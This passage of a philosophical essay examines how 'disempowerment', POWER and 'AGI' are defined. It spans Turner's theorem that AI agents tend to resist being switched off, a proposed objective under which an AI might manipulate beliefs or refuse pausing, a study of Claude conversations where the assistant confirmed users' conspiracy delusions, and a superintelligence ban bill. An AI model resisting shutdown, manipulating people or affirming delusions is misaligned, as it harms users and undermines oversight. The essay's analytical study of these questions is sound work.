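- **(1 − γ) / γ** is a scaling factor that stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the same woman chooses one outcome and stays with it, and that we know nothing about her wishes, so each outcome gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. The discounting cancels out, and her POWER is the average score of the best outcome available to her. With n outcomes, that average is n / (n + 1).

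| Outcomes she can reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

A person who loses two of her four options loses half her empowerment but only a sixth of her POWER. If she has no choice at all, her empowerment is 0 but her POWER is 0.5, because the only outcome left will happen to suit some people. POWER therefore partly measures luck, which is odd for a measure of power.

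Its advantage is clear when we know something about her goals. If she values home at 1 and everything else at 0, losing the care homes leaves her POWER at 1, whereas losing her home reduces it to 0. That matches what most people would say. But someone has to specify her goals, and an official who assumes that old people mainly want medical care will calculate that she has lost nothing by losing her home.

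Turner and colleagues ask what holds for *most* sets of goals, so that their results don't depend on choosing one. They start with any set of goals and their probabilities, and consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state offers everything that another offers and more, at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. They use a related theorem to argue that many AI systems would resist being switched off, since an agent that is off can reach only one state.

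Thorstad doubts that shuffling a person's values has much to do with how anyone behaves. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those two values swapped. The objection also applies to measuring disempowerment, because the woman in the example wants to know whether *she* can still get what matters to her, and what she would want if her values were shuffled is irrelevant.

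Another of Thorstad's examples shows how much the results depend on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. The theorem then favours entering this network, which he calls Dreamland. In a human version, a prison inmate may choose any of a thousand identical cells. If we count each cell as an outcome with its own random score, he has almost 10 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.999, well above the woman's before she lost anything. We could avoid this result by counting the cells as one, since they are all the same to him, but somebody would have to judge which differences matter to people, because the formula doesn't determine that.

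### Knowledge, permission and votes

Both measures concern what an agent could do if it made the best use of its options, which most people can't. Suppose the woman still has all four options, but the forms are so obscure that she can't tell which is which. She still has 2 bits and a POWER of 0.8, but if she picks a form at random, her average score is 0.5, the same as if she had no choice.

Neither measure depends on whether she has her options by right or by someone's permission. If the AI system could withdraw three of them tomorrow but never does, she will still have 2 bits next year. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that people are dominated if someone *can* interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A measure could include this danger if its model of the world included the chance of withdrawal, but people under a kind master would still score almost as high as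 people in a free society.

Power that people hold jointly is the hardest kind to account for in claims about humanity. Suppose three people decide something by majority, and all three vote yes. None of them could have changed the result alone, so each has 0 bits, given how the others vote. Together they have 1 bit, because they could have brought about either result. If a machine takes over the decision and ignores the votes, each person still has 0 bits, so a sum over individuals shows no loss, even though the group has gone from 1 bit to 0. A whole species could be disenfranchised in this way, in Bales's sense, without any individual's score changing.

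Recent work tries to measure the power of many people over a long period. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which Jobst Heitzig co-wrote, proposes one such measure as an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase total human power instead of pursuing some other reward. The paper reports many desirable incentives and some doubtful ones. An AI system with this objective might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let them pause it, or move power from some people to others. Because it would do these things only when they raised the total, the paper leaves open whether they are undesirable. This is hard to accept for manipulation, because if a machine can increase people's measured power by deceiving them, the measure has probably left out part of what power is.

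*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is more cautious. It also measures total human power in bits, and it concedes that any such measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. It therefore recommends that the machine should prefer actions that score well without always taking the best one. The probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

2^(β × Q(s, a)),

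where Q(s, a) is the machine's estimate, in bits, of how well the action serves long-term human power, and β (beta) sets how strongly it prefers high scores. With β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely. With β = 10, it is 1,024 times as likely. A high β protects people from actions that really would disempower them, but exposes them to actions that only seem empowering, as the thousand-cell prison does if one simply counts cells. The right setting depends on how far one trusts the measure.

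### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in what people actually do with AI. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and the group analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with it from 12 to 19 December 2025. They needed a definition that they could apply to a single conversation. In their terms, a person is *situationally* disempowered to the extent that

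- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions don't fit their values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might not mislead her about the facts but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, though she doesn't really value them more. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but the public comment it writes for her might fail to express her view.

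On this account, losing a skill isn't disempowering by itself. People who navigate by satellite and can no longer navigate by the stars are no less empowered. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that aren't one's own.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". Severe cases include an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over decisions across many parts of life.

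| What they looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made a value judgement that was not their own | None found |
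| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

At the first rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were the targets of a conspiracy, or wrote the exact messages they sent to a partner. Some users who sent these messages regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

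Sharma and colleagues counted actual harm only when signs of it appeared in the same conversation, so their rates leave out anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude. They therefore treat those rates as probable lower limits. The rates of potential harm could be too high or too low. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak check because the scale has only four levels, and a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

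In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. This may be because people tend to notice when they've sent a message they regret, but can't recognize a belief as false while they still hold it.

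### A prisoner, a patient and a prosperous citizen

Readers could easily cite these rates as early evidence that AI is disempowering humanity. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and both papers use the word "disempowerment". Applying both definitions to the same cases can show whether the word means the same thing in each paper.

| Definition | A patient with a good doctor she can dismiss | A prisoner who sees his position clearly and acts on his values | Prosperous people who can never again change what their AI-run state does | A user who acts on a delusion that a chatbot confirmed |
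|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bales | No | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Perhaps domination |
| Carlsmith | No | No: he is one person | Yes, if they never chose it | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No: he is one person | Yes, in the relative form | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Empowerment or POWER, for one person | No | Yes | Not if no single vote ever mattered | No |

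The definitions give the same result only for the patient. The prisoner is about as clear a case of powerlessness as one could find, but the definition Sharma and colleagues use for the conversations does not count him as disempowered. They intend this, because they hold that anyone can be empowered *within* a situation, however narrow, by understanding it and acting from their own values. Under the same definition, a dictator would be disempowered if his courtiers lied to him, even though he could have them executed.

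So the study concerns a different explicandum, one closer to self-deception or loss of autonomy than to loss of power. What it measures is still worth preventing, and the adjective "situational" distinguishes the new concept from the old one as long as people use it. A headline that AI "disempowers" one user in 1,300 would drop the adjective and present potential disempowerment as actual.

Sharma and colleagues state that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, but they suggest how the situational kind might lead to the gradual kind. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI systems will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly pass on what the AI proposes, more and more of the economy's work will reflect values that nobody holds.

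A sample of consumer conversations is a poor place to look for this, because the teams that matter will be in companies and ministries. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the sample and had some of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. A programmer who hands her work to Claude usually knows what she is doing and gets what she wants. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could make themselves unnecessary by handing over work in this way, willingly and with good results.

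## When does a precise definition change the subject, and when should a term be dropped?

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, a prisoner who sees his situation clearly is not disempowered. This invites an objection that P. F. Strawson raised to explication in general. In a 1963 essay on Carnap, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that to replace an explicandum is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to giving someone a physiology textbook when he says he wishes he understood the human heart. Even if everything in it is true, the textbook doesn't help him, because he was asking about love.

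A precise definition can also change the subject in discussions of AI. Suppose a citizen asks whether people will keep any say over their lives, and an engineer replies that average empowerment will stay above 1.5 bits. The reply is exact but doesn't answer the question, because a prisoner who can choose among a thousand identical cells has more than 1.5 bits of empowerment and still has little say over his life.

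### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that people usually state philosophical problems in ordinary language, whose vagueness and ambiguity often cause the problems. A more precise language can expose the confusion. The original problem may then be replaced by a clearer one, which Carnap did not consider a loss because he thought the original was never a real problem. For example, the dispute over the right theory of "probability" lost its point once he had separated two meanings of the word.

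He also denied that ordinary language is a permanent standard. People could have grown up with a very different language, and precise languages developed so gradually out of everyday ones that any sharp boundary would be arbitrary. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and a constructed language to a specialised tool such as the microtome, which cuts very thin slices for a microscope.

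This reply is convincing when confusion about a word causes the problem, as it does in many arguments about whether AGI will arrive by 2030. It is much less convincing when someone uses a vague word to express a clear worry. A mother who fears that her children will have nothing useful to do isn't confused about "AGI", and no definition will remove her fear. Carnap seems to have seen the need for a limit, because he said that the new concepts should serve the same purposes as the ordinary concepts that caused the puzzles.

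### Why a useful replacement has to differ

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that the tension Strawson noticed is inherent in explication. Similarity requires the new concept to match the old one, but fruitfulness requires it to reveal something the old one didn't, so the new concept teaches people most where it differs from the old one.

They illustrate the value of such departures with Bordeaux wine. Experts taste young wines to judge how good they will become. The economist Orley Ashenfelter used a formula with only three inputs: summer temperature, rain at harvest and rain the previous winter. It predicts the price of a mature wine much better than the wine's price when young, which reflects the experts' advice. The formula helps because it ignores most of what the experts consider.

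Dutilh Novaes and Reck call the tension a paradox, which seems too strong. Ashenfelter changed the evidence and many of the verdicts, but he still asked what the wine would be worth when it matured. A perfect formula for the number of bottles would not have helped a buyer answer that question. Not every departure from ordinary usage is instructive, either. Zoologists learned a good deal by separating whales from fish, but we learn nothing about intelligence by using a score on which deaf adults cannot get full marks.

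### Same topic, same job or same system

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen answers Strawson by arguing that topics are coarser than meanings, so two people can discuss the same topic even if their words apply to somewhat different things. An astronomy book from 1950 may list nine planets, while a schoolchild today will say there are eight. The meaning of "planet" has changed since the book was written, but we would still naturally say that the two disagree about how many planets there are. A definition can therefore change a word's meaning without changing the subject. Cappelen gives no formula for how much a meaning can change before the topic changes too, because this depends on what people in a given setting would accept as saying the same thing.

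He is pessimistic about whether anyone can change meanings on purpose. Like many philosophers of language, he thinks a word's reference depends partly on its history and on how other people use it, and nobody fully knows these things, let alone controls them. He still thinks people should try. The International Astronomical Union largely succeeded in redefining "planet" because teachers and textbook writers follow astronomers, but no organisation has that standing for "AGI". Contracts and statutes are an exception, because a court will apply the definition written in them even if nobody else uses the word that way.

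Other philosophers ask whether the new concept serves the same function as the old one. Prinzing (2018) defends a test of this kind in *The Revisionist's Rubric*. Cappelen doubts that most words have a function beyond a trivial one, such as "planet" letting people talk about planets. Astronomers, astrologers and toymakers all use that word for quite different purposes. One can answer this objection by specifying which users and which function the test concerns, but then a definition may keep the subject for one group and change it for another.

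Brun thinks it is a mistake to judge replacements one concept at a time. He draws on Nelson Goodman, who described a back-and-forth in which "usage informs the definition, which in turn guides extension of the usage". We change a definition if it classifies a case in a way nobody can accept, but if the definition is too useful to give up, we change our judgment about the case instead. Because several concepts may have to change together, Brun splits Carnap's similarity test into two conditions. One ties the new concept to the particular cases that the old one covered, and the other governs the change from the old system of concepts to the new system as a whole. When zoologists narrowed "fish", for example, people could still say "aquatic animal" to include whales. A definition of AGI that leaves out learning does less harm if people have another term for systems that keep learning after their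 release.

### AGI as a sum of money

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat about $100 billion in profits as AGI, and this agreement is a good case for these tests. People who hoped for AGI mostly wanted cures and freedom from dull work, and those who feared it mostly worried about losing their livelihoods or control over the machines.

Suppose someone warned in 2018 that AGI would make human workers unnecessary, and an accountant announces in 2030 that AGI has arrived because profits have passed $100 billion. To apply Cappelen's test, we can ask whether a journalist could report that what the first person warned about now exists. That report would badly mislead readers, so the topic has changed. Apple made a profit of about $94 billion in its 2024 financial year, mostly from phones and services, without making human workers unnecessary.

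The two companies gave "AGI" a second meaning that held only between themselves. As Cappelen would expect, this did not change what everyone else meant by the term. The danger was that an announcement might be true in the contract's sense while the public understood it in the ordinary sense.

Defining AGI as AI that earns $100 billion in profit makes the term useless as a warning about machines that people can't control. Someone who worries that one company will collect much of the world's income does need a measure of profit, but $100 billion is too low a threshold, since it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

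Applying Brun's approach means looking at the claims that linked AGI with other things, such as "AGI could do a scientist's work" and "AGI might resist being switched off". The profit definition supports neither claim. One could invent new terms to express them, but those terms would cover what most people had already meant by "AGI".

The tests give the same result for this definition, but they can give different results in other cases. A definition based on paid work may preserve the subject for a translator worried about her income but change it for someone worried about machines that deceive their makers.

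### Splitting a term into labelled senses

David Chalmers begins "Verbal Disputes" (2011) with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. His friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. James answers that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it. Once the friends use a different expression for each meaning, they have nothing left to argue about.

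Chalmers turned this into a test. The two people stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of their original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not only about the word. If there isn't, it probably was only about the word, though Chalmers allows that some words, perhaps including "ought", may be too basic to restate.

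Suppose Ana says that GPT-6 Astra is AGI and Ben denies it. Neither of them may now say "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level".

| Restated claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With software that preserves its reasoning, Astra wins unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually need | Yes | Yes |
| Astra remembers what it learned in a game after the run ends | No | No |
| An insurer could give Astra a claims handler's whole job for a year without anyone checking its work | Yes | No |
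| Governments should stop companies from releasing stronger systems for now | No | Yes |

They agree about the games and the memory, so their dispute isn't about those facts. Their disagreement about the claims handler is real, and an insurer could investigate it with a trial. They also disagree about what governments should do, but that is a separate dispute, because Ben would still deny that Astra was AGI even if he changed his mind about releases.

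Suppose the trial goes badly and Ana admits that Astra can't do the job. She may still call it AGI because it can master new games, while Ben doesn't because it can't hold down a job. They now disagree only about the word, so they can speak of "AGI-learning" and "AGI-work" and agree that Astra has only the first.

The best reply to splitting a term is that people often have good reason to fight over the word itself. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss a dispute about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two people can know everything about the horse and still disagree, because calling someone an athlete is a kind of honour and they are negotiating who should receive it. The word "AGI" also brings attention, investment and demands for regulation. If a newspaper prints only "AGI", Ana and Ben will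 each want it to use their own sense, and separate labels won't settle whose sense it should use.

Splitting a term into separately labelled senses therefore works best among people who are trying to understand one another. Forecasters and researchers can usually keep the labels attached, because they can print the full definition next to each result. Splitting works less well in public, where people leave out the part of the label that distinguishes the senses.

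### Dropping the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends the more drastic remedy of no longer using AGI as the field's guiding goal. It argues that the word creates an illusion of consensus, since researchers can all say they are working towards AGI without having agreed on a goal. It also describes a "goal lottery", in which a goal receives money and attention for reasons unrelated to its merits, and a "generality debt", which researchers build up when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The paper proposes that researchers choose specific goals, pursue several of them by several methods, and give more people a say in choosing.

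A hospital group that drops the term "AGI" might ask instead for a system that summarises patients' records with fewer dangerous omissions than its own doctors make. Doctors can dispute whether that system is worth building and later check whether it works, which would be harder with a promise to build AGI "for the benefit of medicine". Dropping the term also worked for OpenAI and Microsoft, who replaced it with dates and a payment cap.

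Cappelen has made a similar proposal about "democracy", a more respected word. In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), he argues that people might do better to stop using the word and talk directly about elections, participation and whatever else they have in mind.

But some hopes and fears are about a combination of abilities in one system, which a list of specific goals can miss. If a regulator tests separately for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, a system might stay within the limit on each test and still be able to persuade an employee to reveal a password, break into a network and stay hidden there for months. People need a term for the combination, and it will probably be as hard to define as "AGI" was.

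Dropping the word "AGI" may also leave the problem unsolved, because people who avoid it tend to say "advanced AI", "transformative AI" or "superintelligence", which raise the same questions about which abilities count and how much of them a system needs. Dropping the word makes sense where something more specific can fully replace it, as in a payment schedule. As a general rule for public debate, though, it would leave people with fewer ways to say what worries them.

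### Keeping the term vague

Some people would keep the term as it is, because a vague word can bring together people who would never agree on a definition. The researchers who met in 2006 disagreed about what AGI was, but the name helped them find one another and start a series of conferences. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that societies often depend on a similar kind of agreement, in which people settle on a practice without agreeing on the theory behind it.

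Vagueness also makes a rule harder to game. California's AI safety law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, so a developer can escape its duties by stopping just short of that number. Tax authorities have long had the same trouble with exact rules. Since 2013, Britain has also had a general anti-abuse rule, which applies to schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Accountants can't design a scheme to stay just under that standard, because it has no exact threshold.

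An exact rule may also be a poor match for the harm it is meant to prevent. English law makes it an offence for parents to leave a child at home alone if this puts the child at risk, but it sets no minimum age. A minimum age of twelve would be easier to apply, but it would permit leaving a frightened thirteen-year-old alone for a week and forbid leaving a sensible eleven-year-old alone for ten minutes.

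This defence depends on having someone independent to interpret the vague words. The British tax rule is hard to game because judges, not taxpayers, ultimately decide what is reasonable. A vague promise is easy to game if the company that made it also decides what it means. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that comes close to AGI has this problem, since OpenAI would mostly be the one interpreting it. Vagueness is also unfair when the penalty is severe. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

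### Who decides, and who checks

If courts, payments or prison sentences depend on a definition, it matters who wrote it and who applies it. Aguilera Briones therefore adds an audit of authority to the five criteria for scoring definitions of AGI. It records

- who wrote the definition;
- who stands to gain or lose from the verdict, and whether the stake is money, a contract, exposure to regulation, a reputation or a theory;
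- who certifies that a system has met the definition;
- whether anyone outside can check the verdict or appeal against it;
- who can revise the definition, who has to approve the change, and what they must disclose.

The audit produces no score. Aguilera Briones argues that a mark such as "independence: partial" would suggest more precision than the evidence allows, and that averaging would let a well-designed test make up for a judge that isn't independent. The audit also distinguishes between kinds of interest, such as a professor's attachment to a theory and a company's stake in a contract.

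Aguilera Briones applies the audit to thresholds that already affect decisions, such as the levels of ability at which AI companies have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model.

| Threshold | Author | Who certifies | Outside check | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Nobody named | None | By OpenAI, with no published procedure |
| Danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | None | By OpenAI, which publishes its reasons |
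| Danger levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | An ambition, not yet a rule | By Anthropic, which keeps a public log of changes |

A company with a stake in the outcome wrote every one of these, but the other columns differ. So a company could, for instance, let outsiders handle certification while still writing the definition itself. OpenAI and Microsoft did roughly that when they added an expert panel to their contract, although the public could not read the whole contract or appeal.

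The two companies could at least renegotiate when the arrangement stopped suiting them, but a government that has copied a foreign definition into its own law has no say when the definition's authors revise it. Aguilera Briones calls such countries "definition-takers" and is particularly concerned with Latin America, where the nineteen countries in a regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. These countries could hardly write every standard themselves, but Aguilera Briones thinks they could train people to test an imported definition, object where it fits badly and refuse a revision, which would cost much less than building a computing industry. A ministry that replaced the foreign definition with one written by a favoured local company would gain nothing, since the audit would find the same conflict of interest.

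The audit can also be applied to its author, Aguilera Briones, who campaigns for this kind of national capacity and would benefit professionally if governments adopted the framework. Aguilera Briones discloses this and replies that everyone who writes a definition has interests, so the sensible demand is that others can inspect and contest the result. That is a fair reply, but disclosure is the weakest item on the list, because a company could disclose everything and still be the only judge of its own systems.

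### What would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

A bill now before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, shows how much can depend on these questions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the full text was not yet public when Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, so people first learned of it through summaries, which differ on what it would ban.

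| Description | What it says the ban covers |
|---|---|
| The sponsors' early summary | AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| A statement from Sanders' office | AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
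| The Associated Press report | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability; AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is the early summary. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* includes the office's statement, and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) is the news agency's account.

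The early summary covers a machine exactly as capable as an educated adult, because such a machine matches human performance, but a ban on AI that *exceeds* human ability would not. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made "superintelligence" widely known, used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. By that standard, the early summary describes something closer to AGI. It may even describe less than AGI, since a system could match people across "a broad range" of tasks and still have a serious gap, such as no lasting memory. That system could be too limited to count as AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still be illegal as a superintelligence under the summary's wording.

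What the early summary covers also depends on the meaning of "disempowerment". A narrow system might be able to do little except design a virus that kills everyone. The summary covers this system if disempowerment includes extinction, as Dung uses the word, but may not if the word applies only to survivors, as Bales uses it. The version that the Associated Press reports avoids this question by adding "destruction".

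The sharpest dispute is over another clause, which bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", as the libertarian magazine Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six of these characteristics, which "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have.

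That conclusion depends on how one reads "automate". A model that runs experiments overnight automates part of the research process, but if the clause means the whole process, today's models may fall outside it. "Greatly accelerate" is no clearer. Reason cites a November estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had begun improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with most of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

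A defender of the bill can reply that it is meant to reach systems early, because a ban that applied only once a machine could overpower humanity would come too late to enforce, and that the sponsors want to pause advanced development anyway. This is a good argument for using a wide definition to trigger precautions. It is a weaker argument for using the same definition to imprison people, especially as Reason reports that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. An engineer is reckless if she ignores a known risk that her system breaks the law, and it is hard to say what she should have known if nobody can say which systems break it. The drafters could let a precursor trait trigger inspection and a pause, and keep the prison terms for a narrower list of abilities that a court could test.

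The bill's name also raises Strawson's objection in a practical form. A voter may support a ban on superintelligence because she doesn't want anyone to build a machine that could rule the world. That doesn't mean she agrees to ban an assistant that helps programmers train other models. There may be good reasons to ban both, but the sponsors have to argue separately for banning the assistant.

By the standards of Aguilera Briones's audit, the bill does better than the companies' thresholds in some ways. Its authors are elected, they published the definition, and anyone prosecuted under it could challenge it in court. They have a political interest in the result, but voters can remove them. Certification is more doubtful, because the officials who judged whether a system qualified would work for a new department that exists largely to enforce the ban. The department would monitor frontier systems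 and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would give it a board of independent experts, but the board would only advise.

Revising the definition is harder still. Congress can amend it, but only slowly, and AI systems change every few months. If Congress let the department revise it instead, the law could keep up, but officials could then expand the crime on their own. A partial safeguard, suggested by Aguilera Briones's criteria, is to publish every revision and apply it only from then on, so that nobody goes to prison for a model that was legal when they trained it.
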